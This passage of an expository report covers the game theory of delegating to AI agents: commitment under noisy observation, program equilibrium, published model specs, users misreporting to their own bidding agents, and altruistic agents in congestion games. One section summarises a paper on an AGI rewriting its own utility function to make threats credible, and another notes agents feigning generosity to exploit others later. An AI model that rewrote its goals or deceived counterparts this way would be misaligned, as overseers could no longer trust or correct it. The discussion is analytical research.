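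In a third equilibrium, the leader presses only 1% of the time, so the game alone does not determine which outcome to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium favourable to the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to many leaders and followers. They found that at least one outcome of the game with perfect visibility approximately survives when the noise is small, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

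In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two views by having students in Berlin play a game with a similar structure. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders pressed in the last round. With 10% noise, only 7 pressed in the first round, compared with 15 in the group with perfect signals, but 14 pressed in the fifth. In another session with 10% noise and ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders pressed in each of the last three rounds.

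Followers mostly treated the signal as true. Across the noisy sessions, they stood firm in only 16 of the 212 cases where the signal indicated that the leader had pressed. Leaders learned to rely on this. The experiment is good evidence that a little noise does not destroy commitment among people, although the game had only two actions on each side. It is weaker evidence about software that computes its best response from a fixed belief about the leader, because such software may ignore a surprising signal, as Bagwell's follower does.

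Observing a commitment may also be costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action leaves payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. The result weakens if players make mistakes, because followers can then learn something by checking. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can keep its full value in a contest where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, again in an equilibrium with randomised choices.

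### Which goals spread when nobody can see them

Visibility matters even if nobody chooses the goals. Heifetz and colleagues showed that distorted goals can spread through a population because of how others respond to them. This mechanism fails when goals are private. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) report that earlier studies found that evolution leads to self-interest when preferences are private and meetings are random.

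One of those studies, by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), varied the probability that agents see each other's preferences. If they always see them and any preferences can arise, only efficient outcomes are stable. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, explains this by what biologists and economists call a secret handshake. Newcomers to an inefficient population can copy the usual behaviour with existing members and cooperate with one another, so they do better and spread.

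Dekel and colleagues find that if agents never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which may be inefficient. For outcomes without randomisation, this finding and the one for fully visible preferences still hold approximately when preferences are almost fully hidden or almost fully visible, respectively. The exception is that some inefficient equilibria that are stable under complete secrecy fail once there is any chance of recognising another agent's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues object that a secret handshake, which lets newcomers recognise each other, requires a more complicated agent than a fixed action does. If that complexity is enough of a disadvantage, the newcomers may not spread.

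Alger and Weibull identify another way for unselfish goals to survive in secret. Let π(x, y) be an agent's material payoff from doing x when the other does y. Their partly moral agent maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The second term, weighted by κ, is the payoff the agent would get if both did the same thing. The stable weight equals the *index of assortativity*, which measures how much more likely agents of a rare type are to meet that type than other agents are.

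In a shared project between two agents, each unit of effort adds 1 to both agents' payoffs, and an agent who puts in x loses x². Its payoff is therefore x + y − x², where y is the other agent's effort. Selfish agents each put in 1/2 and get 0.75, although both would get 1 if each put in 1. A partly moral agent with κ = 1/4 puts in 5/8, and two such agents get about 0.859 each.

If meetings are random, a rare selfish newcomer to a population of such agents gets 0.875, because the partner still puts in 5/8. Selfishness then spreads. But if the index is 1/4, a quarter of the newcomer's partners are also selfish. The newcomer's average payoff falls to about 0.844, which is less than the partly moral agents get, so selfishness dies out.

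The moral agents in this example do better because they meet one another more often, not because their goals give them a strategic advantage, since nobody responds to an agent's goal. The same might apply to copies of one AI model that deal with each other more often than they would by chance, but only if whoever selects the models keeps those that earn the highest payoffs.

### When everyone knows the contracts

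At the other extreme, everyone knows every agent's contract. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can then become the unique equilibrium when the players act through agents. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* calls this a partial folk theorem. Folk theorems usually concern repeated games, where future punishment can sustain many outcomes, but here the players meet only once.

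The shared project illustrates how contracts can do this. Suppose each owner gives the agent the goal of matching its effort as closely as possible to

(1 + z²)/2,

where z is the effort of the other agent. Each agent puts in 1 if the other does, and less if the other puts in less. The only pair of efforts that satisfies both goals is 1 and 1, so each owner gets 1.

If owner 1 switches to a selfish agent, which puts in 1/2, agent 2 puts in 5/8, and owner 1 gets 1/2 + 5/8 − 1/4 = 0.875, less than 1. More generally, if owner 1's agent puts in x, owner 1 gets 1 − (1 − x)²/2, which is highest at x = 1. Because the goals are visible, cooperation is each owner's best choice, even though neither agent's goal includes the other owner's payoff.

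Visible goals do not guarantee this result. If both owners keep selfish agents, each agent puts in 1/2 regardless of what the other does, and neither owner gains by changing goals alone. This example shows how contracts can sustain a good outcome, but it does not reproduce the uniqueness that Fershtman and colleagues prove. Owners who can choose any contract may still have to coordinate on the right pair.

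### Agents that read each other's code

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the shared project, a player could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, put in 1. Otherwise, put in 1/2." If both submit it, each gets 1. A player who submits anything else faces a partner that puts in 1/2, and so can get at most 0.75.

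Tennenholtz's programs respond to the rule that produces effort, rather than to the effort itself as in the previous example, so they can punish a hostile program before it does anything. He showed that programs can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as they could secure alone. These combinations include many poor outcomes as well as the good one.

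Comparing text would also reject a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space. A more tolerant program would have to predict what the other program will do, while the other may be predicting it in turn.

Wärneryd (2014) points out in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* that the set of all perfectly observable rules is not well defined. Suppose there were n possible rules and two actions. A rule that responds to the opponent's rule must assign an action to each of the n rules, and there are 2ⁿ ways to do that. Since 2ⁿ is larger than n, no list of rules can contain every possible response to the rules on the list. Earlier work avoided this problem by restricting which rules players may use. Wärneryd instead restricts what players can observe, so that each learns only which class the other's rule belongs to.

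### What outsiders can learn about an AI system

Real AI systems lie between these extremes. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Outsiders can read such a document to learn what the developer is trying to build. Publishing it also makes departures easier to spot and more embarrassing, which gives the developer some reason to follow it.

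Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. OpenAI has cautioned that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Outsiders therefore must judge whether the developer means what it has published and whether training has achieved it.

Both companies' documents also allow a business that builds on their models to give the model instructions that its users do not see, within limits the developer sets. Suppose a buyer's AI agent tells a seller that it cannot pay more than $16,000. The seller may know the developer's published rules but cannot see what the buyer told the agent. By Katz's reasoning, the seller should assume the private instruction serves the buyer's interests, so an AI agent's reporting the limit does not by itself make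 it a commitment.

A published rule can still be useful to the seller if no private instruction can override it. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest with the other side. If the seller has good evidence that Claude is reliably honest in this way, the seller has more reason to believe what it says about the buyer's limit. In exchange, the buyer gives up the option of having Claude bluff.

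Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies situations where others can observe some aspects of a player's behaviour but not all. In his security setting, a defender chooses how to randomise patrols. This choice is usually treated as a commitment because an attacker can watch the patrols many times before acting. If the attacker can see only part of what the defender does, that reason justifies treating only the visible part as a commitment. An AI agent with public rules and private instructions is in a similar position. Others can plan around the public rules, but must treat the private instructions as choices the agent's user makes at the same time as they make their own choices.

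A rival can check more if a model has open weights, meaning that its developer has released for download the numbers that determine its behaviour. The rival can run a copy on thousands of invented situations before meeting the real agent. But the weights do not contain a readable statement of the model's goal, so the rival learns only how the model behaves in the situations tested. The rival also needs evidence that the agent it meets runs the same weights, without further training or hidden instructions. This problem does not arise in Tennenholtz's game, because the rules ensure that the code the programs read is the code that runs.

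Other agents can observe a system's behavior repeatedly without access to its weights. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, players who keep updating their beliefs in repeated games come to predict each other well. They also warn that players often have an incentive to mislead others about their preferences. For example, an agent that expects many future deals may behave generously in small ones to exploit others in a large one.

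Rare behaviour is hard to learn about even when nobody is trying to mislead. In the report's first example, a self-driving car deterred pedestrians if it failed to yield slightly more than once in 1,001 encounters. Someone who watched 1,000 encounters would have about a 37% chance of never seeing the car fail to yield. Observers could pool what they see, since all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. But they would learn little about a threat that works, because nobody gives the agent a reason to carry it out.

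### Updates and changes of mind

A later update can undo a commitment that everyone could see. Koçkesen and Ok show that in their model, if the employer and the agent can freely renegotiate at any time, delegation has no strategic effect, whether or not outsiders see the contract. In the bargaining example, once the proposer has made the low offer, the responder and her agent would both gain by agreeing to accept it and share the dollar. The tough contract therefore does not deter a proposer who foresees this.

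AI developers can change their systems quickly. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since publishing it in 2024, and Anthropic expects to keep revising its constitution. There is good reason to allow such changes, since developers need to be able to correct harmful rules. But a rule works as a commitment only if the developer can't change it between the time others rely on it and the time following it becomes disadvantageous. For example, if changing a rule requires a month's public notice, the rule can support a negotiation that ends today, but not a promise about next year.

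Downloaded weights are harder to withdraw than a published rule, because the developer cannot alter copies that others already hold. But releasing weights does not bind the person who runs the agent, who can quickly replace the model or change its instructions. To be credible, a commitment has to bind whoever controls the system at the time.

### A system that changes its own goal

In the cases so far, a person or a firm has chosen the agent's goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can choose its own utility function, the quantity it tries to maximise. Normally, such a system would have reason to protect this function, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present goal. Miller and colleagues argue that the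 need to bargain with others can outweigh this reason.

In one example, an AGI wants Alice to be nice and promises her a reward. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward no longer serves the AGI's goal. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. If the AGI could visibly change its utility function so that it strongly disvalued breaking the promise, Alice would believe the promise and be nice, and the AGI would do better by its original goal. The same kind of change could make a threat believable.

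Miller and colleagues think three conditions would account for most cases of an AGI changing its own utility function. The AGI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. A system far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to make the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that if many closely matched systems were competing to survive, the pressure to change could make them all converge on nearly the same goals.

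They present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They say the challenge applies only to a strong version of the thesis, which says this is true in every environment. A powerful system with nobody to bargain with could still keep any goal.

The argument is theoretical, and the third condition is the hardest to meet because current language models have no separate utility function that a negotiating partner could inspect. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that reputation might make the change unnecessary, since a system that expects many future dealings has a reason to keep its word anyway. But they add that reputation is less reliable when a system can rewrite its goals, because it may no longer have the goals it had when it earned the trust.

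The AGI's ability to rewrite its goal also makes the new goal hard to trust. In the paper's opening story, an AGI that has changed its goal searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that would switch it back, because its earlier self may have planted one. Alice would have to rule out such a mechanism too, with less access to the code. She would also need assurance that the AGI will not rewrite its goal again once she has been nice.

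## Should users tell their own agent what they really want?

Most people who use an AI agent specify only part of its objective. For example, an advertiser tells a platform's bidding software what a sale is worth, or a shopper tells an assistant how much they would pay, and the software acts on that information. A false report makes the agent pursue a goal that is not the user's own. That is a reason to report honestly, but the false goal can still benefit the user if it changes what others do.

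### The game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study this as a two-level game in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. Each user enters numbers into their own agent. The agents then play the same game against each other for many rounds, and each user gets the average result, measured by that user's true preferences. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of what to report the *meta-game*.

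The agents are no-regret learners, meaning that over many rounds each does about as well as if it had always played the best single action. A typical no-regret algorithm starts by playing every action equally often, then shifts towards the actions that would have earned more so far. It never chooses actions in order to punish or reward another agent.

The game below has the same incentives as their first example, but the story and the buyer's exact payoffs from rushed deliveries are invented. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

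| | Buyer orders little | Buyer orders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers carefully | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Supplier rushes | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Rushing earns the supplier 1 more whatever the buyer does, so it is a *dominant* action. If both users are honest, the supplier's agent learns to rush, the buyer's agent learns to order little, and each user gets 2.

Now suppose the supplier tells its agent that careful delivery of a small order is worth 5 instead of 1. The agent then prefers careful delivery when orders are small and rushed delivery when they are large. The buyer's agent prefers large orders when deliveries are careful and small orders when they are rushed, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. Average play approaches the game's only equilibrium, in which both agents randomize between their two actions.

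Let q be the share of small orders. The supplier's agent is indifferent between care and rushing when

5q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 4(1 − q),

which gives q = 1/4. If p is the share of careful deliveries, the buyer's agent is indifferent when

3p + 2(1 − p) = 4p + (1 − p),

which gives p = 1/2. By its true payoffs, the supplier earns 2.5 on average when its agent delivers carefully and 3.5 when its agent rushes, so it gets 3 overall. A bigger lie brings more. If the supplier reports c instead of 5, then q = 1/(c − 1) and the supplier gets 3.5 − 2q, which approaches 3.5 as c grows.

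The buyer can lie too. Suppose it reports that a small order with careful delivery is worth 3.9 instead of 3. Large orders then have little advantage under the reported values, so its agent places them only if nearly all deliveries are careful. In the new equilibrium, p rises to 10/11. If the supplier has reported 101, it gets about 3.07 and the buyer gets about 3.72. As both lies become more extreme, the supplier's payoff approaches 3 and the buyer's approaches 4, so both users do better than they would by being honest. The meta-game has no exact equilibrium here, because a slightly more extreme lie always helps a little, but the possible improvement shrinks towards zero.

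A no-regret learner does not reason about the other user's motives, unlike the rivals in the previous section, who could work out a secret goal. The buyer's agent never sees the supplier's report, but it adjusts to the deliveries it sees. In the model, users also enter their reports only once, before play begins, so the supplier cannot switch back to an honest report after the buyer's agent has learned to order more.

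Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such a lie benefits the user in a large class of two-player games. In these games, one user has a dominant action, and the honest result differs from the *Stackelberg outcome*, which is what that user would get by committing to an action first and letting the other side respond. If users can misreport enough of their payoffs, the user with the dominant action gains by lying. In the example, a supplier that could commit to careful delivery would receive large orders and earn 3. It can get the same result by reporting payoffs that make care look best in every case. When each side has only two actions, misreporting one number is enough.

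Lying can leave both users no better off, or worse off. In the quantity market discussed earlier, users who understate their costs to learning agents end up with the same lower profits as owners who distort their managers' goals. In a third example, one user wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Honest users get payoffs of 1/5 and 1/3. If only one user lies, the first can raise its payoff to 1/3, or the second can raise its payoff to 2/5. But when both choose their best lies, they get 1/5 and 1/3 again.

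All these results come from games in which the agents' average play can approach only one outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan show that in other games, the average play of some no-regret algorithms never converges. In those games, a user cannot calculate the best report without knowing which algorithms the agents use.

### Why honesty pays in one auction and not in another

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Suppose an agent bids whatever value its user reports. In the second-price auction, the user does best by reporting honestly, because the report determines whether they win but not the price, and an honest user wins exactly when the price is below the item's value to them.

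In the first-price auction, an honest user who wins pays the item's full value and gains nothing. Let v be the value and F(b) the probability that the rival bids less than b. The user should report the bid b* that maximises (v − b) × F(b). As Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out, the gain over honesty is

(v − b*) × F(b*).

If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 and the item is worth 200, the best report is 100. It wins a third of the time and gains 100 with each win, for an average gain of about 33 per auction.

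The result is reversed when the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated repeated second-price auctions between two agents whose users reported values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon won every auction and paid about 0.27 on average. The average is below 0.5 because the second agent, once it always loses, earns zero from every bid and so never learns to bid its full value. Its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5.

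This rewards exaggeration. Suppose the first user's true value is 0.4 and the rival reports 0.5. If the first user reports honestly, they lose and earn nothing. If they report 1 instead, they win every auction at an average price of about 0.27, for an average gain of about 0.13. However, when one user reports a very high value, the average price is close to half the other user's report, so exaggerating loses money if the rival reports more than twice the exaggerator's true value.

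In a first-price auction, the losing agent does learn to bid up to about 0.5, because it would profit from winning at any lower price. The winning agent learns to bid just above that, so its user pays about 0.5 whether they report 0.8 or 1. A user whose true value is 0.4 would lose money by exaggerating enough to win, and understating the value can only make a user lose auctions worth winning. The learning agent already bids below its user's value, which the simpler agent left to the user.

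Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents that rarely choose actions with a poor record, and only if their play converges. The result also depends on the auction having a single item. In their simulation of a first-price auction for two advertising slots between users with equal values, users again gained by lying to their agents. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 54% of the true value. Together they keep 89% of the value of the slots, compared with about 69% if both are honest. If both report very high values, both lose money.

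An auctioneer could also adapt the rules to learning agents. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) analyses an auction with a random element in which these agents end up bidding the values their users report, whatever other users report. Honest reporting is then optimal again for users, apart from a loss that disappears over time.

### Advertisers and automated bidding

Advertisers often give a bidding agent a budget or a limit on the average cost per sale, instead of a value for each item. The agent tries to win as much value as it can within that limit. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that advertisers can gain by misreporting either limit, in both first-price and second-price auctions.

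One of their examples has two advertisers and four advertising slots, each sold in a second-price auction.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

A's budget is 20 and B's is 49. Each agent bids a fixed multiple of its advertiser's values. If both advertisers are honest, there is an equilibrium in which A's agent bids 0.7 times A's values and B's agent bids 0.91 times B's. A wins the first two slots, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11.

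If A reports a budget of only 10, there is an equilibrium in which A wins the first three slots, worth 72.1, for 10. A's agent now bids A's full values. Winning the last two slots would cost B 30 + 20 = 50, just over its budget. B's agent therefore settles for the fourth slot and bids only about 0.22 times B's values, which makes the other three cheap for A.

But A could also win those three slots after reporting the true budget. If A's agent bid A's full values and B's agent bid about 0.43 times B's values, A would pay 20 for the slots, and neither agent could afford more. So the lower report looks better partly because the comparison is between a good equilibrium after a lie and a worse one after an honest report.

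Alimohammadi and colleagues count an auction as safe for honest advertisers only if the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025) object to this kind of comparison in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. They compare the worst outcome of honesty with the worst outcome of a lie, and separately compare the best outcomes. By both measures, an advertiser in a second-price auction gains nothing by understating its cost limit. When agents must bid a fixed multiple of value, Liaw and Zhu prove this only for two advertisers.

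The result covers cost limits, not budgets, so it does not directly answer the example above. It also compares reports for an advertiser who is consistently pessimistic or consistently optimistic. An advertiser with reason to think a lower report will move the agents to a better equilibrium could still want to lie.

Alimohammadi and colleagues find less reason to lie when all the advertisers value the slots similarly and so compete intensely. They also find an exception in first-price auctions, where honesty is optimal if every agent must bid a fixed multiple of its advertiser's values. However, an agent could do better in these auctions by bidding differently. The model also leaves out that advertisers might respond by splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

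### What determines the gain from a false report

Dube offers a general account of when lying to one's own agent pays. A user can influence the agent only through the report. The actions that some report would produce are the *reachable* actions. The most that a user can gain by lying is therefore

payoff from the best reachable action − payoff from the action that follows an honest report.

Honesty is optimal exactly when this difference is zero, because an honest report then leads the agent to the best action that any report could produce. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and Dube presents the formula as a generalisation of what Kolumbus and Nisan found in auctions. The formula is useful mainly because it separates two ways an agent can be bad. An agent that ignores its user and always bids 10 gives the user no reason to lie, but it may bid very badly. An agent that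 bids well on average may still respond to reports in a way that rewards lying.

The formula also assumes that the other agents follow fixed rules. A false report changes what learning agents learn, so applying the formula to them requires treating a whole course of learning as a single action. The formula still holds in that case, but it does not help a user predict what the others will learn.

### How a limit on the agent can reward lying

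A firm that provides an agent may limit what the agent can do. Suppose a bidding agent never offers more than 40% of the value its user reports, while the best bid is 50% of the true value. The user can get the best bid by reporting 1.25 times the true value. The limit changes what the user has to report to get a particular bid, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making any bid.

Dube proves that if there is one best reachable action, a limit cannot simultaneously make an honest report lead to something else, leave the best action reachable through another report, and keep honesty optimal. If users can still get a better result by describing themselves falsely, some of them have a reason to do so.

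A designer can keep honest reporting optimal for the user by making the unwanted action unreachable whatever the user reports. Alternatively, the designer can have the agent choose the best permitted action for the user, instead of letting it choose freely and then altering its choice with a filter. Both methods can leave the user worse off than an unrestricted agent would.

Dube suggests that the same reasoning applies to the safety training of language models, where limiting the response to an honest request may give some users a reason to misdescribe what they want. This is an interpretation, not part of the proof, and users with a reason to look for a false description may not easily find one. The theorem also includes only the user's payoffs. When a safeguard prevents a harmful act, the user's loss is intended, and a designer who cares about third parties should count it as a benefit.

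In July 2026, Dube tested the prediction on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction, with instructions to maximise the client's expected surplus. It faced one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Without telling the models, the experimenter then replaced every bid above 40 with 40 plus 0.4 times the excess.

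Suppose the item is worth 200. A capable model that is told the true value makes the best bid, which is 100. The limit reduces this to 64, and the client's expected surplus falls from 33.3 to 29.0. If the client claimed a value of 380, the model would bid 190, and the limit would reduce that to exactly 100.

With all 25 models, users gained by misreporting their true value to their agent. Averaged over five true values from 100 to 300, the gain in surplus ranged from 2.2 to 5.8, compared with a best possible average surplus of 37.5. Seventeen models gave identical figures because they all bid half the reported value up to a ceiling of 300. The gain follows arithmetically from this bidding rule, so these 17 results are not independent confirmations.

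The experiment also limited five of the models to a short list of bids. Four picked the best one for an honest client, so the client would have gained nothing by lying. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high. When every bid was capped at 40 instead, honesty was optimal with all 25 models, but the client lost an average of 16.2 compared with the best unrestricted bid.

The paper is a single-author preprint. The experimenter imposed the limit on the models' bids, so the test shows how a limit of this form changes a client's incentives but does not measure how any model's own safety training affects what users report.

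### When the agent serves its provider

A user may have a stronger reason to withhold information if the agent works for someone else. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $100 for a lamp, and a suitable one costs $70. A loyal shopping assistant that knows both figures buys the $70 lamp. An assistant that earns commission for its provider might choose an equally good lamp at $100. The shopper would save $30 by telling that assistant the limit is $70. But a shopper who does not know the prices and claims a limit of $60 gets no lamp, and misses a purchase that would have left them $30 better off.

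Dube recommends that users reveal just enough for the agent to reach the user's best outcome. As the shopper's problem shows, it can be hard to judge how much is enough without the knowledge that the user hired the agent to supply. Evidence that the agent is loyal would make it safer to reveal more, but Dube describes certifying loyalty as an open problem.

Competition might help even if no provider is fully loyal. Kolumbus and Nisan expect that if an auction platform's bidding agent works for the auctioneer, another company will offer advertisers a better one. Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, analyse a related case in which several AI systems with different goals advise one user, who makes the final decision. Each provider commits in advance to how its system will converse with the user, taking into account that the others will do the same.

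Collina and colleagues' main assumption is that the user's goal is close to a weighted average of the providers' goals. For example, suppose one shopping assistant cares about the user's benefit, plus 10 if the user buys brand A and minus 10 if the user buys brand B. A second assistant has the opposite bias. Averaging their goals cancels the biases and leaves the user's benefit. Under this assumption and some further conditions on what the user can learn, Collina and colleagues prove that the user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned system. In one version, the user tries out the systems for a while and then keeps only the best.

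The assumption becomes easier to satisfy as the providers' goals become more varied, but adding providers does not help if they all share a bias. If every assistant gains 10 whenever the user buys anything, every weighted average of their goals includes that 10, and the theorem does not guarantee that the user will hear when it would be better to buy nothing. An equilibrium among competing providers also does not describe what happens if they collude. A user who relies on competition therefore needs to know how the providers' interests differ, as well as how many providers there are.

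## If agents pursue the common good, is the outcome good?

Most of the agents discussed so far serve one person or firm. A designer can also build an agent that gives weight to how others fare, such as a delivery robot that lets other traffic through. This can raise the total benefit, but it may let others exploit the designer. In some games, agents that all pursue the common good can get stuck in a worse outcome than selfish agents would reach.

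### How much an agent has to care

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows their designers' payoffs, with designer 1's first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent defects whatever the other does, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish agents therefore get their designers 1 each, although each designer would get 3 if both agents cooperated.

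Suppose agent 1 adds b times agent 2's payoff to its own. If agent 2 cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3b to agent 1 and defecting is worth 5, so agent 1 cooperates when b exceeds 2/3. If agent 2 defects, cooperating is worth 5b and defecting is worth 1 + b, so agent 1 cooperates when b exceeds 1/4.

A weight below 1/4 therefore changes nothing. Between 1/4 and 2/3, agent 1 yields to a defector, because its own side then loses 1 while the other gains 4. It still exploits a cooperator, because its own side then gains 2, which exceeds the other side's loss of 3 once that loss is weighted. Above 2/3, it cooperates whatever the other agent does.

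When an altruistic agent with b above 1/4 faces a selfish agent, the altruistic agent's designer gets 0 instead of 1, and the selfish agent's designer gets 5 instead of 1. The total rises from 2 to 5, but the altruistic agent's designer is worse off.

If both agents have b above 2/3, each designer gets 3. Either designer could then get 5 by switching to a selfish agent, so the designers face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. In the price market discussed earlier, owners gained by giving their agents some concern for the rival's profit, because the rival responded with a higher price. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent defects whatever the other agent does, so the other designer gains nothing by giving its agent concern for the selfish agent's side. A designer who controls both agents can set b above 2/3 for each, but to sustain cooperation, separate designers would need something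 like the publicly known contracts described earlier, which make one agent's behaviour depend on the other's.

### When altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When outcomes are measured in benefits instead, it is the highest possible total benefit divided by the total benefit in the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 6/2 = 3 for selfish agents and 1 for agents with b above 2/3.

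Altruism does not always lower this ratio. Much of the research concerns *congestion games*, in which agents share resources, such as roads or servers, that slow down as more agents use them. In a linear congestion game, each extra user of a resource adds the same delay. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) credits Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, among others, with proving that the price of anarchy is 5/2 for selfish agents. The total delay in the worst equilibrium of any such game is therefore at most two and a half times the minimum.

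Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, extended the analysis to altruistic agents. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, restate the result for agents that each minimise their own cost plus b times everyone else's. The price of anarchy is then

(5 + 4b)/(2 + b).

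The bound rises from 5/2 at b = 0 to 2.8 at b = 1/2, and to 3 at b = 1, where every agent minimises the total cost. An earlier version of that work, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), shows that the bound also applies to the average cost when the agents are no-regret learners.

Chen and colleagues explain that more situations are stable when agents are altruistic. A move that would benefit one agent may harm several others, and the more the agent cares about them, the more often it stays where it is.

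*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives a small example, which we can picture as two programs sharing four servers. Each program runs either on server A alone or on any two of servers B, C and D. Its running time is the sum of the times below for the servers it uses.

| Server | Minutes with one user | Minutes with two users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.5 |
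| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 |

In the best arrangement, one program uses B and C while the other uses B and D. Each takes 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 minutes, for a total of 15.

Suppose instead that program 1 uses A and takes 10 minutes, while program 2 uses C and D and takes 6. If program 1 switched to B and C, it would take 8.5 minutes, but program 2 would take 8 because they would share C. If program 1 is selfish, it switches anyway. Program 2's best response is then to replace C with B, after which both programs take 7.5 minutes.

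An altruistic program 1 weighs the 1.5 minutes it would save by moving against b times the 2 minutes the other would lose. If b is at least 0.75, it has no reason to move, so the programs can remain at a total of 16 minutes. This move is the first step towards the best arrangement, but it raises the total to 16.5 minutes, so an agent that judges its move only by the immediate effect on everyone will not make it.

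The damage can be much greater when agents share fixed costs. To adapt an example from Chen and colleagues, suppose ten agents share an old platform that costs 20 a year, although a new one would cost 1. Each pays 2. An agent that switched alone would pay 1 instead of 2, but the other nine would together pay 20 instead of 18. If b is 1/2, half of their loss cancels the agent's saving, so nobody has a reason to switch. The group therefore pays twenty times as much as necessary, whereas selfish agents would all switch. In games of this kind with n agents, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − b), which grows without limit as b approaches 1.

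These results describe only the worst equilibrium. Agents that accept more situations as stable may also accept better ones. In linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues show that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + b) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as b rises from 0 to 1. Altruism is therefore more useful when something leads the agents to a better equilibrium.

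Altruism also helps when each agent is too small to affect a resource noticeably, as in city traffic. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, while another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all choose the second road, which is never slower, and spend 60 minutes on it. If they fully counted the delay they cause others, half would take each road. Their journeys would last 60 and 30 minutes, an average of 45. Chen and colleagues show that, with linear delays and very many small agents, the price of anarchy is

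4/(3 + 2b − b²),

which falls from 4/3 to 1 as b rises from 0 to 1.

Milchtaich finds that, with a small number of agents, more altruism never makes the equilibrium worse if two conditions hold. Each additional user of a resource must add at least as much total delay as the one before, and the agents must be able to get from any arrangement to any other by moving one at a time, without any resource's load ever moving away from its final level. The two programs don't meet the second condition, because C and D each have one user before and after the change, and any single move changes the number of users on at least one of them.

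Milchtaich also points out that the price of anarchy usually describes a whole family of games, and that the worst game in the family may change with b. The rise from 5/2 to 3 therefore does not mean that a particular network will slow down if its users become more altruistic.

### Rewarding a team of agents

A designer who controls all the agents can choose a separate reward for each of them instead of a common weight b. Let W be the total that the designer wants to maximise. The simplest choice is a shared reward, under which every agent receives W. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, analysed rewards that isolate an agent's own effect. A central example is the agent's marginal contribution:

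W with the agent − W without the agent.

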